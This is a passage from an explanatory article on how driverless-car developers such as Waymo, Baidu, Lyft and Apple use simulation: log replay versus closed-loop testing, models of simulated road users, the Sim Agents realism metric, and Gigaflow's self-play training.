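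On the other hand, one good habit, such as slowing down when something looks odd, can deal with thousands of entries at once. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog standing oddly on its hind legs in the middle of the road. He slowed down without knowing why, then worked out that the dog was straining against a leash too thin for him to see. He had not needed practice with that particular hazard. The calculations above assume that each fix helps with only one kind of hazard, so they are too pessimistic for software that can generalise like this. They may also be too optimistic, because fixes can fail. Koopman cites a March 2026 press report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

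He thinks the industry is at least a decade away from catching enough of these cases, if it ever does, and that remote assistance makes today's services viable. It does little harm if a car asks for help far more often than it needs to. Waymo's remote team in California helps with about one stop every 200 miles, or some 460,000 stops over the distance in which human drivers would cause one death. But machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they have not seen before, so a car may not detect that it needs help. An assistant may also take tens of seconds to understand the scene, which is fine when a street is blocked but far too slow when a child runs into the road.

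## How a driving simulator turns recorded drives into test scenarios

In a simulator, engineers can repeat a rare situation as often as they like and change its details, instead of waiting for it to happen again on the road. Waymo explained in 2017 how it does this, using the example of a left turn at the corner of South Longmore Street and West Southern Avenue in Mesa, Arizona. A flashing yellow arrow there lets cars turn left when there is a gap in oncoming traffic. A car that turns too early endangers the oncoming cars, and one that hesitates holds up the drivers behind it. Such arrows are rare around Waymo's base in Mountain View but common in the Phoenix area, where the company had just started carrying its first riders.

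### From one left turn to thousands

The process starts with a log of what the car's sensors picked up and how everything around the car moved. Waymo uses the log and a detailed map to build a virtual copy of a junction with the same dimensions, lanes, kerbs and traffic lights.

Engineers then put a new version of the driving software into the virtual car and run the scene again. The conditions are identical, so any difference in the driving comes from the new software. Waymo used re-runs like these to get its cars to inch forward at the flashing arrow and turn after the oncoming traffic had passed. It could then try the new behaviour at every flashing yellow arrow its cars had come across, including more than 60 junctions in the nearby city of Chandler.

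Next, the engineers vary the scene, a process they call fuzzing. They change the speed of the oncoming cars and the timing of the lights, and they add road users who weren't in the recorded drive, such as a motorcyclist riding between the lanes or a jogger zigzagging across the street. Small changes can reverse the right decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the virtual car needs six seconds to clear the junction and the nearest oncoming car is 130 metres away. If the oncoming car is travelling at 45 miles per hour, it arrives in about 6.5 seconds and the virtual car can just make the turn. At 50, it arrives in 5.8 seconds and the virtual car has to wait.

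The engineers enter a reasonable range for each quantity, and the simulator runs all the combinations. *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars*, an August 2017 article in The Atlantic, describes a four-way stop near Phoenix that Waymo turned into 800 scenarios. A few quantities are enough to reach numbers like this, since four quantities with five settings each make 625 combinations, and five make 3,125.

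Nobody can watch all of these runs, so software has to pick out the interesting ones. In 2017, the first check might be whether the car got stuck. Other checks looked for slow decisions or braking outside the right range. During a real left turn in Mountain View, a Waymo car had stopped in the road because a bicycle was approaching. Engineers reworked the software and ran the scene again, with a dashed box marking where the real car had been. The virtual car kept going and left the box behind. Waymo's Critic model now does much of the scoring of simulated runs.

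The engineers also keep hard scenarios as regression tests, which they repeat on each new version of the software to check that it can still do what the last one could. By 2017 Waymo had added 20,000 scenarios to its library from staged tests at Castle, a former air force base in California, where employees played the other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. By 2020 the library had grown to more than 40,000 structured scenarios, not counting variations, and some of them showed events that happen once in hundreds of millions of miles (Waymo, 2020). Baidu's engineers also replay and vary recorded events in the simulator for their Apollo Go robotaxis, to find out whether they have fixed a known fault (*Apollo World*, 2026).

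Regression tests partly answer Koopman's point that every software update may invalidate the miles driven before it, because engineers can test a new version against all the old hazards before it drives on a road. Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's vice president of engineering, told The Atlantic that a cycle of changing and testing the software had once taken weeks and now took minutes. Waymo still used its test track and real roads to check what it had learned in simulation.

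### Objects and lanes, or full sensor signals

Most of Waymo's simulations in 2017 left out the cameras and lidar. The simulator supplied each pedestrian's position directly, so the software did not have to find pedestrians in the sensor data. In this kind of object-level simulation, a road user is little more than a box that moves over a map of the lanes, with a position, direction, size and speed.

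Simulation takes little computation when each road user is represented by a few numbers. A hundred road users amount to several hundred numbers at each step, whereas a single colour image of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains nearly 2.8 million. Baidu's simulator has to produce images for ten cameras and signals for four lidars, ten times per simulated second.

At the Mesa junction, an object-level test gives the software the speed of every oncoming car, so it can show whether the software chooses a safe gap but not whether the cameras would have recognised the flashing arrow in low sun or spotted a motorcycle behind a van. Waymo accepted this limitation because separate tests had shown that its software could recognise a wide variety of pedestrians. Dolgov also doubted that more detail was always worth the cost, and thought that tests with real cars might be better value for hazards such as oil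 slicks and huge potholes.

Sensor-level simulation produces images and lidar signals, so it can test the software from end to end. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways of doing it. Simulators built on game engines draw the scene from handmade 3D models. Engineers can control everything in the scene, but the pictures differ noticeably from real camera images. Other simulators reconstruct a real place from a recorded drive, often as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that they can show from new angles. Generative simulators use a learned model to produce realistic pictures, but they need a lot of computing power, and objects may change shape or appear from nowhere.

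| What the simulator supplies | Computing cost | What it can test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and lanes | Low | Planning, timing and giving way | Failures to see or recognise something |
| Sensor signals from a reconstructed place | Higher, though some systems run in real time | The whole software, close to the recorded route | Anything the original cameras did not capture |
| Sensor signals from a generative model | Usually the highest | The whole software, even in scenes nobody has recorded | Faults that show up only with real sensor signals |

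Reconstructions get worse as the virtual car moves away from the recorded route, because the original cameras did not record the scene from there. Li and colleagues measured this with UniAD, a driving model that detects the objects around the car. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its detection score was 0.380 with real images. With images from their own simulator, which software had cleaned up, it was 0.265 on the recorded route and 0.242 three metres to the side. Most of the drop therefore came from switching to simulated images rather than from leaving the recorded route.

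They also labelled each moment of a test by whether the car was still close enough to its recorded route for the images to be trustworthy. Across four driving models, 64% of the crashes that were the tested car's fault happened while the images were trustworthy. Poor images may have caused the rest.

Generative models can avoid some of these gaps, and Waymo now has its own, the Waymo World Model. Speed is a problem for such models because the simulator has to finish each set of sensor signals before the driving software can make its next decision. Baidu's engineers first trained a model that refines its output in 35 passes, then a faster one that needs only four and gives fairly similar results.

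### Why log replay fails

In log replay, which Waymo calls open-loop simulation, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. The traffic is realistic as long as the tested car drives exactly as the original car did. But new software is meant to drive differently, and the other road users won't react when it does.

Suppose the car in the recording drove at 15 metres per second (about 34 miles per hour), with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software detects a pedestrian near the kerb and brakes gently, losing 2 metres per second every second. After three seconds it has slowed to 9 metres per second, and it holds that speed. The car behind continues at 15 metres per second, as it did in the recording. It closes the gap by 9 metres during the braking and by another 6 metres in each second after that. It hits the tested car 4.8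 seconds after the braking began, so the new software fails the test even though it drove sensibly.

In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) at Lyft's self-driving division tested a program that had learned to drive by copying people. They tested it first with log replay, in which the other cars can't react to it, and then with simulated drivers that could. Rear collisions fell from 60 to 2. A few of the 60 came from a real fault in the program, because the car had failed to move off at a green light and the recorded car behind had driven into it.

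Log replay also made that fault look less serious than it was. At some junctions, the program would not start until the cars around it moved. In log replay they always moved, because they had done so in the recording, and the program then started too. With reactive traffic, the other cars waited and so did the program. The number of tests in which it was too passive rose from 32 to 124. The simulator may have caused some of this increase, since the simulated drivers had also learned by imitation and had the same habit of waiting for others.

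Researchers often use "open-loop" for an even simpler test, in which the software proposes a path at each moment but the car never follows it. The score is the distance between the proposed path and the one the human driver took. *WorldOcc* (2026) compared these distances with scores from tests in which the software controlled the virtual car. Across nine versions of driving software, the correlation was only 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One very simple program stayed within 0.36 metres of the human path on average, nearly the best result. When it had to drive, it scored 0.183, compared with 0.864 for retracing the recorded drive.

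Small errors matter more in a closed-loop test, where each one puts the car in a slightly unfamiliar position and makes another error more likely. Open-loop scores still have some use. According to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), Waymo researchers found that, within one family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures followed a regular relationship as data and computing power grew, but this relationship did not hold between different designs.

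### How closed-loop simulation works

In closed-loop simulation, the scene responds to what the driving software does. The simulation advances in short steps, such as a tenth of a second. In each step, the software sets the steering and braking, a model of the car's physics calculates its new position, and the simulated road users respond to that position. A sensor-level simulator also has to produce new images before the next step begins.

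The simplest simulated drivers follow a rule that sets their speed according to the gap to the car in front and how fast it is closing. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan driving benchmark, uses such a rule to reduce false collisions. In the braking example, if the driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes just as gently, the gap shrinks by 6 metres and settles at 14 metres. The test can then continue and show how the software deals with the pedestrian.

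Li and colleagues ran 656 tests twice, once with log replay and once with simulated drivers who kept to their recorded path and speed until something blocked them. Crashes that were not the tested car's fault fell from 195 with log replay to 9 with the simulated drivers. Nearly all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and hard braking came before only 6% of them. Crashes that were the tested car's fault rose from 113 to 139, but the increase may be due to chance.

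The problem affects mature software too. In tests by Baidu's engineers, the company's robotaxi software got through 92.3% of ordinary scenes without a collision under log replay and 98.9% with reactive traffic. The second figure may overstate the software's safety, since simulated drivers who give way too readily will hide real faults. In busy scenes, Baidu's most cautious simulated drivers collided with the tested car 2.1% of the time and its most aggressive ones 15.6%.

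Closed-loop simulation lets other road users respond to the tested car, but it loses some realism. Bergamini and colleagues trained their simulated drivers on 1,000 hours of recordings. When the researchers put a stationary car in front of a simulated one, the simulated car avoided a crash 97% of the time, whereas a car replaying its recorded path always crashed. But after five seconds of ordinary driving, the simulated road users were on average 3 metres from where the real ones had gone, even though the tested car had followed its recorded path.

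### From Carcraft to Simulation City and after

Waymo's simulator, Carcraft, began as a tool for playing back recorded drives. Engineers mainly wanted to see what the software would have done at tricky moments when a human driver had taken over. They then turned those moments into scenarios. By 2017 Carcraft contained models of Austin, Mountain View and Phoenix. Engineers could script the exact movements of its simulated road users or have them follow behaviour that Waymo had modelled on millions of miles of real driving. By 2020, according to Waymo's *Off road, but not offline*, the simulator could also produce realistic sensor data when the virtual car left its recorded route.

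These tests were mostly short, so they could show that a car got round a double-parked vehicle, but not how well its skills worked together over a whole journey. In July 2021, Waymo's *Simulation City* introduced a system that generates complete trips, such as a 20-minute taxi ride across San Francisco or an 11-hour truck run from Phoenix to Dallas. It can reproduce raindrops and glare on the sensors. Engineers can also load the map of a city where Waymo has never driven and use data from elsewhere to estimate how people there might behave.

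Simulation City is also designed to make events as common as they are in reality. For example, most drivers who are following too closely will brake in time, but a distracted one may not. The system draws each outcome at random, with probabilities based on Waymo's driving and outside crash data. Over many runs, the mix of outcomes should approach the mix on real roads. Carcraft's variations helped find weaknesses, but they could not show how often a weakness would matter on real roads.

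In October 2023, Waymo (2023) still cited Simulation City as an example of the tools it used to evaluate its software. It was then releasing Waymax, a much lighter simulator for outside researchers that draws its scenes from more than 250 hours of recorded driving. *Waymax* (2023) describes the design. The Waymo World Model followed in February 2026. Waymo (2026) says the model can re-drive a recorded trip along a completely new route without the visual breakdowns of a reconstruction, although long scenes remain harder to compute.

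### What the mileage totals mean

In early 2015, Google was simulating three million miles of driving a day. Waymo simulated 2.5 billion miles in 2016 and up to eight million a day in 2017. By April 2020, it was simulating about 20 million miles a day and had simulated more than 15 billion in total, compared with 20 million driven on public roads.

The latest figure is from August 2026, when Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* said that the Critic examines "millions of road miles traveled each week (and tens of billions in simulation)". The tens of billions are more likely to be a running total than a weekly figure, which would be at least 140 times the 2020 rate. At its 2020 pace, Waymo would have reached a total of about 61 billion simulated miles by then. Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026* gives a running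 total of more than 20 billion, but alongside only 20 million real miles, so its figures probably date from around 2021.

Waymo's real driving may well have grown faster than its simulated driving since 2020, when it had 750 simulated miles for every real one. Its cars have now driven 270 million miles, according to an October post by Waymo (2026). If it has simulated 61 billion miles, the ratio would be about 225 to one.

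The totals are large because Waymo runs many virtual cars at once. In 2017 it had up to 25,000, which works out to 320 miles each per day. If they ran around the clock, they averaged 13 miles per hour, a normal speed for city traffic.

Many of the simulated miles are also nearly the same. If each of the 800 scenarios at the four-way stop covers 200 metres, they add 100 miles to the total, all at one junction. Waymo might simulate a single tricky road hundreds of thousands of times in a day. The variations show how the software handles that road, but they include far fewer different situations than the same distance in ordinary traffic.

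Waymo chooses its simulated miles for their difficulty and leaves out most of the monotonous motorway driving. Huei Peng, who ran a driverless-car laboratory at the University of Michigan, told The Atlantic that cutting the boring parts could make a thousand miles as useful as a million. Engineers may therefore learn much more from a simulated mile than from a real one. But because hard situations are more common in the simulator, crashes per simulated mile can't be used to estimate crashes per real mile unless the developer corrects for the difference. Waymo regards real driverless miles as irreplaceable.

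A large share of the simulated miles are tests. If each of Waymo's 40,000 library scenarios were half a mile long, running them all on 1,000 versions of the software would take 20 million miles, as many as Waymo simulated in a day in 2020. Those miles would contain no new situations, and the software would not learn from them. Engineers changed the software to handle the Mesa junction and the bicycle in Mountain View, then used simulation to check whether the changes worked. AlphaZero's games, by contrast, directly supplied the data used to adjust its network.

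Waymo now also uses closed-loop simulation for reinforcement learning, so its software learns from some of its recent simulated miles, as AlphaZero learned from the games it played against itself. Waymo's published totals do not separate these practice miles from test miles. The 2.5 billion simulated miles from 2016 are therefore poor evidence that the software had practised enough for simulation to make it superhuman, if simulation could do that.

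## Simulating how other road users behave

A closed-loop simulation needs road users that respond to the tested car, and no rulebook specifies how people respond. Drivers settle who goes first by creeping forward, slowing early or holding back, often within a second or two. They also speed, run red lights and look at their phones. Waymo uses its world model to ask "what if" questions about recorded drives, for example whether its car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. The answer depends on how the other driver would have reacted, which the simulator has to generate.

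### Fixed rules

The cheapest way to supply it is the car-following rule that the nuPlan benchmark uses, the Intelligent Driver Model. Its formula for a driver's acceleration is:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

In the first line, v is the driver's speed, v₀ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and a is the strongest acceleration the driver uses. The actual gap is s, and the gap the driver wants is s*. In the second line, s* is the sum of a minimum distance s₀, the distance the car covers in a safety time T, and a margin that grows with Δv, the speed at which the gap is closing. The symbol b is a comfortable rate of braking.

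Suppose the driver's preferred speed on an empty road is 20 metres per second, with s₀ = 2 metres, T = 1 second, a = 1.5 metres per second squared and b = 2 metres per second squared. When the driver is travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind a car moving at the same speed, the driver wants a gap of 17 metres and the acceleration is almost zero. If the car in front slows to 13 metres per second, the gap the driver wants grows to 26 metres and the driver brakes at 1.4 metres per second squared.

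A driver simulated with this formula always notices and brakes. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes such drivers as too accommodating, whereas log replay makes drivers seem far more aggressive than they are. The formula also covers only how a driver follows another car. *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that pedestrians in nuPlan just repeat their recorded movements.

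### Imitating recorded drivers

Another approach is to train a neural network to predict a recorded driver's next movement from the map and everyone's recent positions. The network can learn habits that nobody has written down. Bergamini and colleagues built simulated drivers this way at Lyft.

In training, the network always predicts from a position where a human driver really was, but in simulation it has to continue from positions it produced itself. If its car drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, the situation is slightly less common in the recordings, so the next prediction is slightly worse and the car drifts further. Because people seldom drift towards the kerb, the recordings contain few examples of how to correct the drift.

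In the worst case, the network never recovers. Suppose it has a probability ε of making its first mistake at each step, and drives badly from then on. Over T steps, the expected number of bad steps is the sum of 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ for t from 1 to T. If εT is small, this is roughly:

εT² / 2

Suppose the chance of a mistake at each step, ε, is 0.001 and a drive lasts T = 80 steps, or eight seconds at ten steps a second. An imitator that never recovers from a mistake would average about 3.2 bad steps, while one that corrected every mistake at once would average εT, or 0.08. Doubling the length of the drive quadruples the average for the imitator that never recovers and doubles it for the one that corrects at once. Real imitators recover from some mistakes, so they fall between the two.

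Errors also spread from one road user to another. Fan and Han (2026) explain in *Hi-FLoop* that a small error in one car's position can change where paths cross and who has right of way. Everyone else should then behave differently too.

The effect can be large, as Montali and colleagues found with Wayformer, a Waymo model that predicts paths. When the model made a new plan every half second, its simulated road users were on average 2.6 metres from where the real ones had been. When it planned every tenth of a second, and so built on its own output five times as often, the average distance was 6.9 metres. Planning less often is a poor solution, though, because a simulated driver can't react between plans.

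A better way to train the network is to let it drive and correct it from wherever it ends up. The winner of Waymo's 2023 challenge for simulated road users was the only entry trained this way. But crashes remained common. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) report that road users simulated by two leading models of 2024 collided in 5–6% of scenes and left the road in 6–12%, while the recorded drivers rarely or never did either. When a car being tested crashes in such a simulator, an engineer first has to find out whether the simulated driver was to blame.

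### Generating everyone's movements together

Many of the leading models work like text generators, which build sentences from short units called tokens and predict each token from the ones before it. A traffic model's tokens are short pieces of movement, such as continuing straight at a certain speed or slowing while turning slightly left. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACER*, grouped recorded movements into 200 tokens, each covering a fifth of a second. At every step, the model calculates the probability of each token for each road user, draws one token for each of them and moves everyone accordingly. The probability of a particular set of movements is:

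p(aₜ | a₍<ₜ₎, c) = p(aₜ¹ | a₍<ₜ₎, c) × p(aₜ² | a₍<ₜ₎, c) × … × p(aₜᴺ | a₍<ₜ₎, c)

Here c is the map and the starting situation, a₍<ₜ₎ is everything that all N road users have done so far, and aₜ¹ is the next token for the first of them. Each road user's next token depends on the shared past, but the tokens within one step are drawn independently. If two drivers reach a narrow gap together and each has an even chance of going, both will go a quarter of the time, and they can react to each other only at the next step. *RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) uses half-second tokens, and a car at 15 metres per second covers 7.5 metres in that time.

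Paths that look sensible for each road user separately can clash. Fan and Han try to prevent this with a model that proposes eight futures for the whole scene and chooses one. All road users keep to that future for eight seconds, although the model revises the details every half second.

### How the Sim Agents Challenge measures realism

The usual test of these models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Waymo's *Sim Agents* sets out the current rules. Entrants receive one second of a recorded scene and its map, and must simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Each version includes all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians present at the start, up to 128 of them. Each scene has only one real future, so the score measures how likely that future was, judging by the 32 simulations.

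To score a car's speed, for example, the evaluation pools its speeds from all 32 futures and sorts them into bins. For each moment of the recording, it then finds the share p of simulated speeds that fall in the same bin as the real speed. Over T moments, the score for speed is:

m = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

The total is a weighted average of ten such scores, which fall into three groups. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) introduced the model of the same name. The table compares that model with the recorded drivers, whose scores come from *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026).

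| Group | What it compares | Weight | AutoWorld | Recorded drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed and changes in turning speed | 20% | 0.4931 | 0.5565 |
| Interaction | Collisions, distance to the nearest object, time to collision | 45% | 0.8143 | 0.8576 |
| Map | Leaving the road, distance to the road edge, running red lights | 35% | 0.9185 | 0.9593 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.7865 | 0.8330 |

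AutoWorld's total is the highest in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' comparison. Ahmadi and colleagues report 0.7867 for their own model, but they assume a perfect score for red lights, and the comparison lists the model at 0.7857. The total for recorded drivers was calculated by using their real paths for all 32 futures. It dates from 2024, before Waymo added red lights to the score, so the gap between AutoWorld and the recorded drivers is approximate.

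Even the recorded drivers score below 1, because the evaluation ignores timing. If a car spends half the recording at 5 metres per second and half at 10, perfect copies of its path put only half of their speeds in each bin, so they score 0.5 for speed. Road users that keep their last speed and heading score 0.3985 overall. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives 0.653 for SUMO, a traffic simulator with fixed rules, on the 2024 version.

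The best models have nearly equal scores. *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Pei, 2026) reports a realism score of 0.7858 for a model that ranked first on the leaderboard when it was submitted. Ahmadi and colleagues used the realism score as the reward in reinforcement learning and gained only 0.0026 on the validation scenes. They suspect that scores have stopped rising much partly because of flaws in the metric. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the company is not holding a formal contest in 2026, but its leaderboard remains open.

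### Why a high average can hide bad rare behaviour

Suppose a driver runs a red light in one scene out of 10,000. The test set has about 45,000 scenes, so four or five would include a driver doing this. If a model scored 0 instead of 0.8 on those scenes, its average score would fall by 0.00008, which is less than the 0.0001 gap between AutoWorld and the runner-up in Pourkeshavarz and colleagues' comparison.

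Thirty-two futures are also too few to check whether a simulator produces rare actions as often as real drivers do. If drivers in a certain situation run a red light once in 1,000 times, even a perfect simulator will show no one running it in 97% of its sets of 32 futures. Montali and colleagues add that the recordings contain few examples of unusual driving, and that several entrants designed their models to avoid collisions. This helps their scores, but it can also remove the distracted drivers that a badly driven car should sometimes hit.

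Collisions and leaving the road carry half the weight in the score, and the evaluation counts only whether each happened during a simulated future, not how often. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse added one collision to each of 32 copies of the recorded paths, which cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57. Adding a collision at every moment of a single copy barely changed the score.

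The recordings contain mistakes too. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2% of the recorded paths appeared to include a collision and 16.3% appeared to leave the road. Cornelisse attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors. A driver with exactly the recorded movements but no collisions or departures from the road scored only 0.72, which would have ranked it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), an imitator similarly scored higher (0.755) than a self-play model that collided less often (0.725).

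Another weakness of the official evaluation is that it includes only some of the road users in each scene, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds collision and violation rates for all moving road users. The score also doesn't measure how the simulated people would react to unfamiliar driving software, because the entrant simulates the tested car too. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested this separately on nuPlan. AutoWorld had a collision rate of 8.1% when it controlled every car. When a separate rule-based program drove the tested car, the rate of collisions between that car and the simulated road users was 10.5%, and with a learned program it was about 13%.

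Engineers can also ask for rare behaviour directly. Gu and colleagues give a language model a role, such as someone retrieving an object, and have it choose that person's actions every two seconds. In ten types of scenario that software could check automatically, the simulated people did what the researchers intended 89% of the time. They accelerated much like the people in nuPlan's recordings but moved about twice as fast, at 2.0 metres per second instead of 0.97. The method doesn't estimate how often real people behave in these ways.

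### Who goes first at a narrow gap

Other road users would complicate training even if a simulator could copy each of them well. Cornelisse and colleagues observe that most of self-play's successes have come in variants of zero-sum games, such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss, and that driving is probably different. Everyone on the road can lose or save time together.

Suppose two cars approach a gap between parked cars from opposite ends, and only one can fit through at a time. Each driver can go or wait. The table gives the seconds each driver loses, with the first driver's loss first.

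| | Second driver goes | Second driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| First driver goes | 30, 30 | 0, 3 |
| First driver waits | 3, 0 | 6, 6 |

If both drivers go, they meet in the middle and have to work out what to do. If both wait, they waste a few seconds before one of them moves. Their combined loss ranges from 3 to 60 seconds, so this is not a zero-sum game. If each driver makes a definite choice, there are two stable outcomes: the first driver goes and the second waits, or the reverse. In each, either driver would lose more time by switching alone. The payoffs give no reason to prefer one outcome to the other, so people need a convention, such as giving priority to the nearer car or the one going uphill.

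Suppose that copies of a driving program have learned by self-play to let the nearer car go first, while local drivers let the uphill car go first. When two drivers follow the same convention, whichever it is, each loses an average of 1.5 seconds. When the program meets a local driver, the two conventions might favor the same car half the time, and the average loss is then still 1.5 seconds. In the other half, both cars go or both wait. If these two outcomes are equally likely, the average loss in that half is 18 seconds. Over all its meetings with local drivers, the program loses an average of 9.75 seconds, more than six times as much as when it meets its copies.

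The program's best choice depends on what people do. If the other driver goes with probability q, the program loses an average of 30q seconds by going and 3q + 6(1 − q) seconds by waiting. Going is better only when q is below 2/11, or about 18%. The program can't learn q by practicing against copies of itself, because q describes how people behave. This is one reason some researchers, including Chang and colleagues, tie self-play to a model of recorded human driving.

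A simulator that gets q, the share of other drivers who go, wrong will teach the wrong habit. If its drivers follow a formula that makes them always give way, q is 0, and a program that practises with them will learn to go every time. If 30% of real drivers go, the program then loses an average of 9 seconds per meeting, compared with 5.1 seconds if it waited.

Real drivers decide in stages, rather than each making a single choice at the same instant. One edges forward, watches whether the other slows, and then commits or stops. This helps them settle who goes first even without a shared convention, but it makes their behaviour harder to simulate. A simulated driver has to respond as a person would when another car creeps forward half a metre, and a model that moves everyone in half-second steps may miss the exchange.

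The value of q can also change. If driverless cars always wait at gaps, drivers who notice this will do best by always going. That outcome is stable too, and the driverless car loses three seconds every time. Recordings from streets with few driverless cars can't show how many people will learn to do this, so a model trained on those recordings will keep reproducing the older habits until developers collect new data.

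## Training a driver by self-play

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, reports the closest test of AlphaZero's method on driving. Its program learned to drive entirely among copies of itself, without recordings of human drivers. The program started by driving at random and covered 1.6 billion km (about a billion miles) in less than ten days on one computer with eight GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. At cloud prices of under $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000. Waymo simulated 2.5 times that distance in 2016, but much of that was for testing, while Apple used all of its simulated driving for training.

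### The Gigaflow training loop

Apple's simulator, Gigaflow, represents the world as objects and lanes. Researchers also use the name for the program trained in it. Each of eight GPUs runs 4,800 separate worlds at once, for a total of 38,400, with up to 150 road users in each world. The worlds use eight synthetic maps with 136 km of lanes in total. The software stretches, skews and flips these maps into 128 variants. Road users start at random places and head for random destinations. A single neural network controls all of them, and in training it makes a new decision every 0.3 seconds.

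For each decision, the network receives the road user's own speed, steering angle and position in the lane, the shape of the nearby lanes and road edges, and the state of the traffic lights. It also receives the position, direction, speed and size of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres, but not where they are going. It then picks one of 12 actions, each combining one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three changes in sideways acceleration. Unlike AlphaZero, it does not search through possible futures before it acts.

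The researchers had to write the score themselves. A road user earns 1 for reaching its destination or a waypoint on the route. It loses points for leaving the road, running red lights, accelerating or braking harshly and driving against the direction of the lane. For a collision at v metres per second, the reward is:

−(α + 0.1v)

The simulator draws α at random between 0 and 3 for each road user. In a collision at 5 metres per second, a driver with α = 0 loses 0.5, half of what it gains by reaching the next waypoint, while a driver with α = 3 loses 3.5. Most of the other weights vary too, so some drivers are cautious, some run red lights and a few drive against the traffic. Road users range in size from roughly a pedestrian to a vehicle 7 metres long. Up to 5% of them occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply for no reason.

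The network receives the weights of the road user it is controlling, but not those of the others. It therefore has to cope with neighbours whose aims it can't observe, even though they are all copies of itself. This partly solves the problem that a copy is a poor stand-in for a human driver. But the variety in aims comes from the researchers' settings, and nothing ensures that it matches the variety on real streets.

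Training also uses a second network, the critic, which predicts the total reward that will follow from each situation. If an action turns out better than the critic predicted, training makes that action more likely in similar situations, and if it turns out worse, less likely. The size of the difference between the result and the prediction is called the advantage. In ordinary driving it is usually close to zero, so Gigaflow discards the roughly 80% of steps with the smallest advantages. This resembles the remedy that Liu and Feng's theorem suggests for rare events, except that the software finds the informative moments by itself. Discarding the other steps raised the training speed from 530,000 to 1.2 million steps a second. In smaller experiments, a version that kept every step never became as good, and failed to reach up to 5% of its destinations in time.

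Skills appeared in stages. In one test, several motorway lanes narrowed to one. After 100 million steps of training, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided each other, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, or 90 million km of driving, all of them merged reliably. They needed the full trillion steps to learn to handle a junction without traffic lights where road closures forced three streams of traffic together.

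### Gigaflow's scores and its 3 million km between incidents

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the program in three simulators it had not trained in. CARLA sends a car along routes with staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who darts into the road. Its driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each violation. On the CARLA Leaderboard 1.0 routes, Gigaflow scored 93, and the best earlier program scored 90. On nuPlan, Gigaflow scored 93.8 against 92.2. In Waymax, it collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a program that imitated human drivers.

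In the nuPlan and Waymax tests, the surrounding cars started from recorded positions but then followed versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, whose simulated drivers tend to be too accommodating. The paper's description of these tests as driving among recorded humans is therefore generous. The pedestrians in nuPlan repeated recorded movements, and four of the program's 15 collisions there involved pedestrians who walked into its car without reacting. The researchers blamed only five of the 187 Waymax collisions on their program.

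Gigaflow averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents (collisions or departures from the road). American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures measure different things. Every other driver in Gigaflow's run was a copy of the same program, and the researchers had set all of them to put safety first. They also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, raised the decision rate to 15 a second and made each car appear 10 cm larger on every side. The result shows that the program can drive very reliably among cautious copies of itself, but not how often it would crash among people.

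Reaching this level took a good deal of work on the simulator. Once crashes became rare, uncommon software bugs caused most of the remaining ones. Many cars "left the road" through gaps in the map, some less than a millimetre wide. The researchers repeatedly trained new versions, watched videos of the failures and fixed the bugs they found. AlphaZero did not have this problem because its simulator was exact.

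Gigaflow did not have to detect nearby road users, because the simulator supplied their positions directly. It also did not drive a real car in public traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make claims about how such programs perform in the physical world until someone has transferred them there.

### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (August 2026), Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu in Estonia followed Gigaflow's general approach with free software called PufferDrive. They replaced the synthetic maps with a detailed map of Tartu, which has 436 km of lanes, because they hope to run a car there.

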